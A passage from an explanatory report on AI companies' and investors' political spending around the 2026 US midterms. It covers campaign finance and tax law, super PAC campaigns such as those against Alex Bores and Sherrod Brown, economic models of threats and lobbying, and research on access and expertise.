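| Federal contractor's money to a candidate, party or super PAC | Banned |
| Other individuals and companies to a super PAC | None |
| Independent expenditures | None, except for contractors and foreigners |
| Lobbying by a company | None |

Contribution limits apply separately to primary and general elections, so an individual can give a candidate $7,000 over both and a PAC can give $10,000. The law also used to cap a donor's total gifts to all candidates and parties, but the Supreme Court struck down that cap, as the Congressional Research Service's *Campaign Finance Law* explains. One person could therefore spend about $3.3 million giving the maximum to a candidate for each of the roughly 470 congressional seats up for election in 2026.

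Super PACs exist because of two court rulings in 2010. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court held that preventing corruption could not justify limits on independent expenditures, which freed companies to make them. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court then applied the same reasoning to limits on gifts to groups that make only independent expenditures. According to the FEC's summary, these groups must still register and report.

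The tax code makes lobbying a little more expensive. A company can deduct an engineer's salary from its taxable profit, but not the cost of lobbying Congress. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, $1 of lobbying costs a company as much as $1.27 of ordinary expenses. That difference is far too small to explain the gap.

The biggest change in 2026 came on June 30, when the Supreme Court ruled in *NRSC v. FEC* that Congress may not limit what a political party spends in coordination with its own candidates. A party can now plan unlimited advertising with a candidate's campaign, which a super PAC can't do. The Court thought other rules were enough to prevent corruption, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). Money that a donor gives to a party and directs to a particular candidate counts towards the donor's limit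 for that candidate, and parties must disclose what they receive.

The law firm Akin's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination between Political Parties* points out that the ruling did not raise the caps on gifts to parties. One donor can give a party's three national committees up to $265,800 in total for general use over two years. Greg Brockman's own $12.5 million gift to Leading the Future was 47 times as large. In *NRSC v. FEC*, Miles, Rothbloom and colleagues (2026) expect parties to attract more money after the ruling, but super PACs and 501(c)(4)s to remain popular.

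### Do the caps bind?

If the caps were limiting total giving, we would expect many donors to give the maximum. In 2000, only 4 percent of PAC gifts to congressional candidates were at or near the $10,000 limit, according to Ansolabehere and colleagues. The average gift from a corporate PAC was about $1,400. PACs could legally have given six times as much to the same candidates.

The cap is tighter today because it is still $10,000 and inflation has cut its value by almost half. But the average corporate gift would have had to grow sevenfold to reach the cap, so most company PACs probably still give well below it.

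The 4 percent figure is evidence only about the cap on what a PAC gives out. A PAC could also give little because it raises little in voluntary donations. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new PAC can accept at most $5,000 a year from each employee. An employee who gives that much for two years pays for one maximum gift to one candidate.

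Legal limits don't seem to have been the main constraint in 2000 either. PACs spent about $300 million on overheads and other costs that the companies, unions and associations sponsoring them could legally have paid from their own funds. If those sponsors had paid, PACs could have nearly doubled their gifts. Organisations could also give unlimited amounts of their own money to parties as "soft money", a loophole that Congress restricted in 2002. They gave about $380 million this way, more than PACs spent on candidates. The ban on direct company gifts therefore diverted some money, but organisations gave very little even through the unlimited channel, compared with the $2 trillion federal budget.

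If legal limits had been holding back large amounts of corporate money, that money should have entered elections after the 2010 rulings that allowed super PACs. In *How Political Institutions Constrain the Power of Corporate Money in Politics* (Cato Unbound, 2013), the political scientist Raymond La Raja cites an estimate that the 2012 elections cost $6.3 billion, or about 18 cents for every $100 of federal spending, compared with 15 cents in 2000.

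La Raja also reports that the vast majority of corporations had not given to a super PAC. He thinks most considered the risk too great for the limited payoff, because the press punishes companies for large political gifts. Many companies favour contribution limits, perhaps because a limit gives them an excuse when a politician asks for more.

The 2010 rulings mattered for AI policy because, before them, the Brockmans could not have given $25 million to a group that campaigns for and against candidates. But Leading the Future finished the 2026 election with more than $20 million unspent, and no law stopped it from spending that money. So caps on campaign gifts can't be the main reason companies and very rich people spend so little.

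### Why a small direct gift can be worth more

The caps reduce what a large donor gets for each dollar, because they apply to direct gifts to candidates, which are the most useful kind. A candidate can spend a direct gift on staff, travel or anything else the campaign needs, but a super PAC can't pay those bills because that would count as a contribution. It has to guess what the campaign wants and run its own advertisements, which may repeat or contradict the candidate's message.

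Candidates also pay less for advertising than super PACs do. In the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election, federal law entitles candidates, but not super PACs, to the lowest rate a broadcaster charges for comparable time. If a station charges a candidate $1,000 for an advertisement and a super PAC $3,000, a $7,000 gift to the candidate buys seven advertisements that would cost the super PAC $21,000.

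A direct gift may also bring a conversation with the candidate at a fundraising event, although super PAC donors can meet candidates too.

This advantage ends at $7,000 for each donor and candidate. A billionaire who wants to give more has to use a less efficient channel, so the cap lowers the marginal return on large sums. It restricts a large group of well-paid people much less. If 1,000 employees of AI companies each gave $7,000 to the same ten candidates, they would give $70 million, almost as much as all the AI super PACs spent on Congress. Each candidate would receive $7 million, which is more than most House campaigns cost.

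But each employee would have to give $70,000, and would have the usual incentive to let the other 999 give instead. Their employer could not legally reimburse them, because federal law bans contributions in another person's name.

### The contractor ban and Anthropic's gifts

AI companies that sell to the federal government face a stricter rule. The FEC's *Federal government contractors* explains that a contractor may not give to candidates, parties or anyone else for use in federal elections. A 2011 FEC opinion confirms that the ban covers gifts to super PACs. The ban starts when negotiations begin or the agency requests proposals, whichever is earlier, and lasts until the work is finished. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* notes that it can cover a bidder who never wins the contract. A federal appeals court upheld the ban in 2015.

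The ban does not cover state and local elections or the personal money of a contractor's employees. A company with federal contracts could therefore fund super PACs for state races, as Meta does, and its executives could still give to federal super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First network.

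Penalties can also be small. Jensen and Wittenwyler's *Government Contractors And Pay-To-Play Laws* describes the first fine for a contractor's gift to a super PAC, $34,000 for a gift of $200,000. A company with valuable contracts probably has more to fear from publicity and its government customers than from a fine of 17 percent of its gift.

The contractor ban may have shaped Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action. Anthropic (2026) announced the first $20 million in February as support for public education and AI safeguards, and did not mention any restriction on election work. Many news outlets assumed the money would pay for campaign advertising. Two months later, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that Anthropic had barred the money's use in federal elections. The company disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied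 with the ban.

In July, Anthropic said it had also barred the use of both its gifts in state and local elections. The contractor ban does not require this, so it is probably not the only reason for the restrictions. Anthropic may also have wanted to avoid being seen to pay for attacks on politicians.

Even with the condition, Anthropic's $40 million could let Public First Action spend more on elections. A 501(c)(4) may not make election work its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that it must stay below half of the group's spending. With only the $60 million or so that it raised from other donors, Public First Action could spend just under $30 million on elections. If it also spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, its total spending rises to $100 million and its election limit to just under $50 million. The other donors' money could cover all of that election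 spending, provided they have not attached conditions too.

It can also be hard to tell education from campaigning. Transformer describes an advertisement in which Public First Action said that New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked voters to call him about AI safeguards. Because the group didn't tell anyone how to vote, the advertisement didn't necessarily count as election work under the tax rules.

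### Disclosure and the Delaware companies

Disclosure rules don't cap spending, but they could discourage it by making donors and suppliers public. In May 2026, the watchdog Campaign Legal Center (2026) complained to the FEC that two super PACs in the Leading the Future network were hiding whom they paid. American Mission, which supports Republicans, had reported that more than 94 percent of its spending went to Summit Ridge Media Group. Think Big, which supports Democrats, had paid almost 97 percent to Lantern Production Consultants.

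Summit Ridge and Lantern registered in Delaware on the same day in October 2025. Each gave a mail centre in Nevada as its address, and neither had a website. According to the complaint, both are shells that pass the money on to the real suppliers, whom the super PACs should have named. The complaint covered about $10.5 million in payments. By late October, The Intercept had counted $17.4 million through Summit Ridge and $21.3 million through Lantern, according to Bot Mutiny.

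The complaint does not accuse the super PACs of hiding their donors. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that suppliers may have wanted to avoid public scrutiny for working against AI regulation. Political consultants also usually work for only one party, and could lose clients by helping a network that supports both. If that is why the network used the companies, then disclosure discourages suppliers from joining an unpopular campaign, but not enough to stop them.

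Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment but had earlier told Wired that its tactics were legal. The FEC has not been able to rule on the complaint. It needs four members to act, and CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reports that it was down to two. A Senate committee approved two nominees on December 1 (Greenwood, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, 2026), and the full Senate was due to vote on December 7 (Greenwood, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*).

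Voters may not learn much even from complete filings. The Texas Tribune describes an American Mission advertisement that called a congressional candidate a "Trump conservative" and never mentioned AI. A viewer would have had to look up the group to learn that AI investors had paid for it.

### Tax limits on charities and foundations

Tax law probably restricts safety donors more than campaign finance law restricts companies. Most safety philanthropy probably goes through charities and private foundations, because gifts to them are tax-deductible.

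By default, a charity cannot make lobbying a "substantial part" of its activities, a vague standard. It can instead choose a fixed allowance under section 501(h) of the tax code. The allowance is 20 percent of the first $500,000 that the charity spends on its mission each year, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to a total of $1 million.

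A charity that spends $5 million a year can therefore use $100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $175,000 = $400,000 for lobbying. It can spend at most a quarter of this, or $100,000, on asking the public to contact legislators about a bill. A charity that exceeds its allowance pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, and it can lose its charitable status if it goes far over for several years.

| Yearly spending | Lobbying allowance | Share of spending |
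|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% |
| $2 million | $250,000 | 12.5% |
| $5 million | $400,000 | 8% |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% |
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% |

These limits leave charities more room to lobby than they seem to. For a charity, lobbying means taking a position on specific legislation. Research on AI risks doesn't count, and neither does pressing a federal agency to change a rule. Small charities can also spend a larger share of their budgets on lobbying than big ones can. If the $400 million ceiling for safety advocacy in 2026 were divided among 80 charities with $5 million each, they could legally spend a total of $32 million on lobbying. That is slightly more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia combined would spend on federal lobbying in a year at their third-quarter pace.

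Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, have no such allowance. A foundation that pays for lobbying owes a 20 percent tax on the money, and a further 100 percent if it doesn't correct the mistake. It can still support a charity that lobbies, as long as it doesn't earmark the grant for lobbying. If a charity plans a $1 million project that includes $150,000 of lobbying, a foundation can give the project up to $850,000. It can also give the charity a general grant, and the charity can decide to spend part of it on lobbying within its own allowance.

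A donor who wants to fund a large lobbying campaign can avoid these limits by giving to a 501(c)(4), but loses the tax deduction. If the deduction saves 35 cents per dollar, then for $65 after tax, the donor can give $100 to a charity or $65 to a 501(c)(4). A charity that spends $5 million a year could use only about $8 of that $100 for lobbying, while the 501(c)(4) could use all $65. The charity is therefore the better choice for funding research, but the 501(c)(4) is much better for lobbying.

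Money that is already in a foundation is harder to redirect to lobbying. A billionaire who has put most of their giving into a foundation would have to pay for a lobbying campaign with other money, which they couldn't deduct. This probably tilts safety funding towards research. But donors who still hold their own fortunes can fund either, so tax law can't fully explain why they would fund so little advocacy.

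## Can money work as a promise or a threat?

A threat to fund a politician's opponent can work without anyone spending the money. That could explain part of Tullock's puzzle, because campaign records leave out spending that politicians feared but that never happened. The cryptocurrency industry may have gained influence this way around the 2024 elections. AI investors copied its methods for the 2026 midterms with much less success, probably because AI had become so unpopular that the industry's support could lose a candidate votes.

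### Promises that nobody can enforce

No court will enforce a trade of money for votes, so a company that gives money to a legislator and doesn't get its tax break can't sue, as it could sue a builder who took its money and didn't build. An explicit trade is also a crime, so the two sides can't safely spell out the terms. The legislator can take the money and vote the other way, or, if the vote comes first, the company can decide not to pay.

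This risk reduces what a company will pay for a favour. Suppose a tax break is worth $10 million to a company, and the company sees a 40 percent chance that the legislator will keep the bargain and Congress will pass the measure. It should then pay no more than $4 million, and less if a later Congress might repeal the tax break.

People who deal with each other for years have some reason to keep their word, because a cheat loses future business. But most campaign gifts are too small to hold a legislator to a promise that is politically risky to keep. A PAC that gives the maximum of $10,000 in every two-year cycle gives $50,000 over ten years, and few legislators would risk their seats for that. Informal bargains should therefore work best for favours that carry little political risk, such as a technical clause that few voters will notice.

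The lack of enforcement can't explain most of the gap, though. Suppose a company would pay at most $79 million, the amount AI super PACs spent on Congress, for a law worth $10 billion to it. It must then think that paying gives it less than a 1 percent chance of getting the law. Broken promises alone are unlikely to make the odds that low.

### How a threat can replace spending

Most economic models of campaign money treat a contribution as a deal between a donor and the candidate who receives it. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) also includes the candidate's opponent. In its model, an interest group can tell a candidate that it will fund her opponent if she refuses to support its policy. She may then support the policy just to keep her opponent from getting the money.

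Suppose two candidates are level in the polls, and an AI company wants both of them to oppose a safety law. A candidate who opposed the law would lose 3 points, because some voters want it. The company can afford enough advertising to gain a candidate 4 points. It tells both candidates that if only one of them opposes the law, it will spend all the money helping that one.

| | B opposes the law | B supports the law |
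|---|---|---|
| **A opposes the law** | Level, company spends nothing | A leads by 1 point |
| **A supports the law** | B leads by 1 point | Level, company spends nothing |

Candidate A does better by opposing the law whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore oppose it, neither gains an advantage over the other, and the company spends nothing. Anyone who looked only at the company's spending would wrongly conclude that it had no influence.

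The threat fails if the company's policy is too unpopular. If a candidate lost 5 points by opposing the law, advertising worth 4 points would not make up for it, and both candidates would do better by supporting the law.

A group can also combine a small payment with a large threat. In one of Chamon and Kaplan's examples, a group gives $2,000 to the stronger candidate and threatens to give $10,000 to her opponent if she refuses to help. She responds as she would to a gift of $12,000. The weaker candidate gets nothing but still gives as much support as $8,000 would have bought, because defying the group would raise its gift to his rival from $2,000 to $10,000. The $2,000 therefore buys as much support as $20,000 would without threats.

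The model predicts that a group with a single policy aim will rely on threats in close races and give money mainly to candidates who are almost sure to win. When one candidate is far ahead, only her position is likely to matter, so the group gives her money in exchange for more support for its policy.

Chamon and Kaplan tested this on House elections from 1984 to 1990. They looked at PACs that gave at least a quarter of their money to each party, since these probably cared more about a policy than about which party won. These PACs gave an average of $182,000, in 2010 dollars, to candidates who won more than 60 percent of the vote, compared with $133,000 to candidates in closer races. More partisan PACs gave more to candidates in closer races. The less partisan PACs also rarely funded both sides of the same race. Even in near ties, only about 7 percent of their money went to contributions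 that cancelled each other out.

This fits the model, but a company that only wants to be on good terms with whoever wins would also give to safe candidates. The evidence that groups make threats is mostly anecdotal. Tobacco PACs divided their money almost evenly between the parties in 1990. Democrats then backed laws and lawsuits that hurt the industry, and by 1998 the Democrats' share had fallen to 21 percent, while the industry's total giving had risen almost fourfold. That looks like retaliation, but it means any earlier threat had failed to deter the Democrats.

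If threats do work, a lot of the money that gives an industry influence could go unspent. In the 1998 election cycle, sugar PACs gave $1.2 million to House candidates. Eleven of these PACs had at least $10,000 in reserve, the most that each could give to one candidate. Together they could have threatened each of the 435 House winners with giving $110,000 to an opponent. Those threats would have totaled $48 million, 40 times what sugar PACs gave. Chamon and Kaplan say that counting this money lowers the ratio of the industry's benefits to its contributions to about ten to one. But they put the industry's gain at $1 billion a year, or $2 billion over the two-year cycle, which implies a ratio of about 40 to one.

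But this calculation counts the same money many times. A PAC with $10,000 left can threaten 435 legislators but punish only one. It would also be spending the money after the vote is over, so the threat works only if legislators believe the group will spend it to protect its reputation. A super PAC with a large balance makes this easier to believe, because its donors have already set the money aside for elections.

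Chamon and Kaplan also predict that lifting spending limits gives interest groups more power without necessarily making them spend more, since a large group may get what it wants just by threatening to spend larger sums. Corporate influence could therefore have grown after the 2010 court rulings even though most corporations gave nothing to super PACs.

### Paying only for the deciding vote

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2000) shows how a lobbyist could win over a committee with promises the lobbyist never has to pay. Suppose a three-member committee decides by majority on a proposal that would cost each member $100,000. The lobbyist promises each member $110,000 for a yes vote, but only if exactly one other member also votes yes, so that each yes vote is decisive. The table shows what one member gains or loses.

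| How the other two vote | If the member votes no | If the member votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | $0 | $0 |
| One yes, one no | $0 | $10,000 gain |
| Both yes | $100,000 loss | $100,000 loss |

For each member, voting yes is never worse than voting no and is sometimes better, so all three vote yes and the proposal passes 3–0. Nobody cast a deciding vote, so the lobbyist pays nothing, and each member is $100,000 worse off. Bribing a single official with the same preferences would have cost at least $100,000, and paying committee members simply for voting yes would have cost $200,000.

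A real lobbyist would struggle to do this, because the offer is plainly a bribe, it is complicated to explain, and the members have to believe the lobbyist can afford to pay. The scheme also assumes that members don't mind how they personally vote, and Dal Bó shows that the price rises quickly if they do. If each yes vote costs a member another $50,000, perhaps because voters at home disapprove, the lobbyist has to spend at least $150,000. If that cost is $500,000, the price is $1.2 million.

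A looser version of this logic does seem plausible in Congress. A legislator who expects an industry's bill to pass anyway gains little by opposing it and may make a rich enemy. If enough legislators think this way, the bill can pass even if most dislike it.

### Fairshake and the 2024 elections

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, came close to applying Chamon and Kaplan's model. Sledge describes how it built up a huge reserve, then used it to punish candidates who wanted stricter regulation and reward allies in both parties. In 2024 it spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a California congresswoman who came third in the state's Senate primary. It then spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry who chaired the Senate's banking committee. When Brown lost, Fairshake announced that he would be leaving the Senate "thanks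 to our efforts", White recalls.

The industry soon got a law it wanted, the GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in mid-2025. It set federal rules for stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a steady value against the dollar. The Senate passed it 68 to 30 and the House 308 to 122, with many Democrats in favour.

It is hard to show that Fairshake's money caused this. Brown lost by less than 4 points in a state that Donald Trump won by 11, so he could easily have lost without Fairshake. Republicans, who were already friendlier to cryptocurrency, also won the presidency and the Senate in that election.

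Many Democrats had also sided with the industry before Brown's defeat. In May 2024, 71 House Democrats voted for a bill on regulating cryptocurrency markets. In July 2025, after the $40 million campaign against Brown, 78 voted for a similar bill, only seven more. But Porter had already lost by May 2024 and Fairshake's reserve was public knowledge, so fear of the super PAC may have influenced the earlier vote too.

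The crypto industry also did not get everything it wanted. Eight months before the 2026 elections, White described the industry's policy agenda as incomplete in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend*.

Brown ran for the Senate again in 2026 and won, even though the industry spent $64 million to stop him. White argues that much of the industry's leverage came from legislators' fear of its super PACs, and that this election greatly weakened that leverage.

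### Why win rates prove little

Fairshake's spokesman gave an industry newsletter a different account of 2026, saying the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White sorted the races by how competitive they were and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to backing losing candidates.

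A group that gave one dollar to each of the 74 favourites would have had the same perfect record. In the competitive races, tossing a coin would have picked nine winners on average.

Giving to safe candidates may still be sensible. Chamon and Kaplan's model predicts such giving, and a grateful legislator with a secure seat can be useful for decades. But a threat depends on money being able to decide an election, and a safe candidate's victory is no evidence of that, because the candidate would have won anyway.

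### The campaign against Alex Bores

When Leading the Future launched in August 2025, it said it would oppose politicians it saw as holding back the AI industry, Fortune (2025) reported. The network shares a strategist with Fairshake, according to Citation Needed. Public First, by contrast, promises to support legislators who lead the push for AI regulation, according to Fortune (2026).

Chamon and Kaplan's model has only one interest group, but a rival group can make the first group's threat much weaker. If one network threatens a candidate with $5 million of attacks and the other promises $5 million of support, the candidate may be able to ignore both.

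The two networks fought their most expensive contest over Bores, in the June 2026 New York primary. Leading the Future's side spent $8.2 million attacking him, and Citation Needed lists $13.2 million in support from Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's super PAC for Democrats.

*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts Public First's share higher, at about $15 million. That figure may include an allied group. Transformer lists $1.9 million from a separate super PAC, You Can Push Back, which would bring support for Bores to $15.1 million.

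Most of Public First's spending on the race came very late. The PAC's June 10 filing, an FEC *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), gives a running total of $3.9 million for Bores, so the PAC must have spent more than $9 million in the last two weeks. The race took up about 70 percent of the $18.5 million that Transformer records for the PAC in all elections.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher, but it isn't clear that the attacks caused his defeat. Lasher was already the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support him. Outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million on the race.

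The attacks may even have helped Bores. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026), published the day before the vote, argued that he had gained support since the attacks began. The polls can't settle whether the attacks helped him. Earlier in the race, each side had shared a poll that seemed to show its own spending was working, and the results differed so much that Transformer could not tell whether the money had any effect (*Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*).

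Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future gained no obvious ally in Congress. Its $8.2 million could still have been worth spending as a warning to other legislators, but the warning was confusing because Bores lost even though Public First spent $5 million more supporting him than Leading the Future spent attacking him. A state legislator who looked only at the money might conclude that sponsoring an AI law attracts more help than harm.

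Leading the Future gave almost no other candidate such a warning. Of its reported spending on federal candidates, 78 percent went to supporting them and practically all the rest went to opposing Bores. The network mounted no comparable campaign against Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law on frontier AI and also ran for Congress.

### Safe seats and South Carolina

After the New York primary, the networks spent far less. Sledge's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that they had put $50.7 million into primaries but $8.5 million into the general election by late October, and that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

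Leading the Future still had $34 million at that point, which it could have spent against any of 435 House members. Multiplying the two numbers, as Chamon and Kaplan do for the sugar industry's reserves, gives a threat of almost $15 billion, but the money would have paid for about four more campaigns like the one against Bores.

Public hostility to AI is one likely reason for the retreat. A Public Citizen researcher told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised the building of data centres. But super PACs often prefer primaries anyway, because fewer people vote in them and party loyalty can't decide the result. Sledge also suggests that the industry may have seen safe seats as a way to gain a few friends in Congress, since a few members can sometimes stop a regulation.

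The industry's largest spending on a competitive general-election race was in South Carolina, which had not elected a Democratic senator since 1998. Two super PACs in the Leading the Future network spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than 4 points. The table gives Sataua's figures for this race and three others.

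| Race | Network | Candidate backed | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future | Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Lost |
| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th district | Public First | Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | Lost |
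| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,000 | Won |

These losses are no better evidence than Fairshake's wins. Democrats took control of Congress that night, and most of the Republicans whom either AI network had backed in close races lost. Money also failed in races that had little to do with AI. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) notes that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. A fairer test would compare the results of candidates whom AI groups supported with those of other candidates from the same party in similar places.

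In October, before the election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reports. Altman had a reason to distance himself from Leading the Future, which had embarrassed OpenAI, but he was also criticising a project that OpenAI's president had helped to fund. After the election, WIRED concluded that the network had not had much impact, in an analysis Stan also cites.

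### Were legislators afraid?

How legislators responded to the threat is better evidence of whether it worked than the election results are. A threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, so Leading the Future may have made only one large attack, on Bores, because every other legislator had complied, or equally because it disliked the result and stopped.

No published study seems to have compared which AI bills legislators sponsored, or how they voted, before and after the super PACs appeared. Scattered evidence suggests the threat did not deter many of them. Leading the Future named Bores as a target in November 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act a month later, although with lower fines than an earlier version. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia attacked AI super PAC money in his state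 Senate campaign, won his race in June and said he would keep working on AI policy, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

By the autumn, Sledge had noticed candidates competing to look more supportive of AI safety, which is the opposite of what an effective threat should produce.

This evidence is biased toward legislators who resisted. Fiefia had good reason to tell reporters about defying the industry, while a legislator who quietly dropped a bill out of fear would have no reason to mention it and would leave no trace in the voting record. The super PACs also can't have caused all of the resistance, since the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI rules in July 2025, a month before Leading the Future launched.

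Legislators who side with the industry may have agreed with it from the start. Leading the Future's arm for Democrats spent $1.1 million supporting Ritchie Torres, a New York congressman who scores 3.4 in Newsweek's ratings of members' views on AI, which run from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). Party could also explain much of what looks like the effect of money. On data centres, the average rating is 3.64 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats, according to Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*.

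### When support costs votes

Voters had turned against the industry by the time its super PACs were ready to spend. Rouhandeh cites a September poll in which more than 75 percent of people had fears or concerns about AI's growth, and reports that seven in ten Americans opposed data centres in their communities. On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win.

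In the earlier example with two candidates, this hostility weakens the threat in two ways. A candidate loses more votes by siding with the company, perhaps 5 points instead of 3. The company's advertising also becomes less valuable, because an opponent can attack the candidate it supports over the source of the money. If the company's support loses a candidate more votes than its advertising wins, the threat fails, because she is better off if the money goes to her opponent.

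A super PAC can avoid some of this by not mentioning AI. The advertisement for Chris Gober, a "Trump conservative" in Texas, mentioned only investing in technology to "defeat China", and The Texas Tribune (2026) credits it with helping him win his primary. Politicians know who paid for such an advertisement even if most voters don't, so it can still serve as a warning. But leaving out AI works only until an opponent tells voters who paid, as Andrews did in South Carolina.

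The threat probably still has some effect on details that few voters follow, such as the revenue threshold in a reporting rule. A legislator who gives way on the threshold loses almost no votes, so even the roughly $20 million that Leading the Future had left could persuade her.

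## Do access and expertise matter more than money?

Access and expertise probably explain more of the AI industry's influence than its campaign money does, and both cost little compared with the value of the policies at stake. In September 2026, according to news reports, Meta's chief executive drafted the White House's safety agreement with AI companies about a week after he thought of it. But companies with excellent access still lose policy fights, and officials who seem to be influenced are often getting help with something they already wanted to do.

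### Lobbying as free staff work

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who are already allies. This doesn't fit the way scholars have traditionally described lobbying, as either exchange or persuasion. A group either gives a legislator money or other support in return for votes, or gives her information that changes her mind. In both cases, it should concentrate on undecided legislators, because its allies would vote with it regardless.

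*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, explains why lobbyists help legislators who already agree with them. A legislator supports many more causes than her office has time to work on. A lobbyist can research a problem for her, draft a clause or find out how other members will vote. This doesn't change her views, but it lets her do more for the causes she supports. A legislator who opposes the lobbyist's cause has no use for the help.

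Suppose a senator cares equally about AI safety and veterans' housing, and her staff split 100 hours a month evenly between them. A lobbyist then does 20 hours of the AI work for free. To keep the split even, at 60 hours each, the staff move 10 of their own hours from AI safety to housing. The lobbyist's 20 hours therefore add only 10 to AI safety, and the other 10 go to housing.

The lobbyist can avoid this by giving help that is useful only if the staff also work on the issue, which is why Hall and Deardorff compare lobbying to a matching grant. If a good briefing makes each staff hour on AI twice as productive, the senator may well keep all 50 hours on the issue and get twice as much done.

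This theory fits the weak link between money and votes, since free help should change how hard a legislator works on a bill, not how she votes. In a 1990 study of three House committees, Hall and Frank Wayman found that sympathetic members who received more contributions also did more committee work.

The theory also helps to explain low spending. Taxpayers already pay the legislator and her staff, so the lobbyist only has to supply what the office lacks. The office can also use only so much help. A tenth lobbyist's draft amendment adds almost nothing, because the legislator has no time left to read it. But a group without allies gets little from this kind of lobbying, however much it spends.

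### What donors and former aides can get

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether donors get better access in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A liberal advocacy group, CREDO Action, asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had given to campaigns. It told 64 randomly chosen offices that the visitors were local campaign donors and told the other 127 only that they were local constituents.

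| Most senior person who met the group | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 3 of 127 offices (2.4%) | 8 of 64 offices (12.5%) |
| Any senior official | 7 of 127 offices (5.5%) | 12 of 64 offices (18.8%) |

The visitors in both groups were donors, so only the way they were described can explain the difference. The numbers are small, though, and more than four-fifths of the offices sent no one senior even when the visitors were described as donors. In an earlier experiment, Michelle Chin, Jon Bond and Nehemia Geva (2000) asked congressional staff to fill in a hypothetical schedule, and the staff favoured constituents but not PACs.

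A meeting with a legislator also might not change anything. Matthew Camp, Michael Schwam-Baird and Adam Zelizer ran four field experiments in two state legislatures, randomly choosing which legislators professional lobbyists would approach. In *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), they report no effect on what the legislators did.

Clients still pay a lot for lobbyists' connections to politicians. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, followed former congressional aides who had become lobbyists. When the senator a lobbyist had worked for left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24 percent, or about $180,000 a year. The fall was immediate and did not continue an earlier decline. The lobbyist knew as much about taxes or telecoms as before, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection.

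Expertise still has value. In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi compared it with connections. When a politician moved to a new committee, connected lobbyists often began lobbying on that committee's subjects, which suggests that they were selling their relationship with the politician. But Bertrand and her coauthors also found a group of specialists whom politicians from both parties listened to. Connections raised a lobbyist's pay more consistently than expertise did.

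Ten connections to senators, at $180,000 each, would cost $1.8 million a year, which seems low for something that might influence a decision worth billions. Thousands of former aides in Washington compete for clients, which probably keeps the price far below what a connection might be worth to the buyer, so a low price doesn't show that access has little effect.

### Officials depend on what companies know

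AI companies can offer policymakers more than most lobbyists can, because they have the models and the data on how people use them, and they employ many of the people who understand them. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (2023) found that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 to save about $20 million a year. That is a little over $40 million in today's money, roughly what the 11 technology companies that Issue One tracks and their trade associations spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

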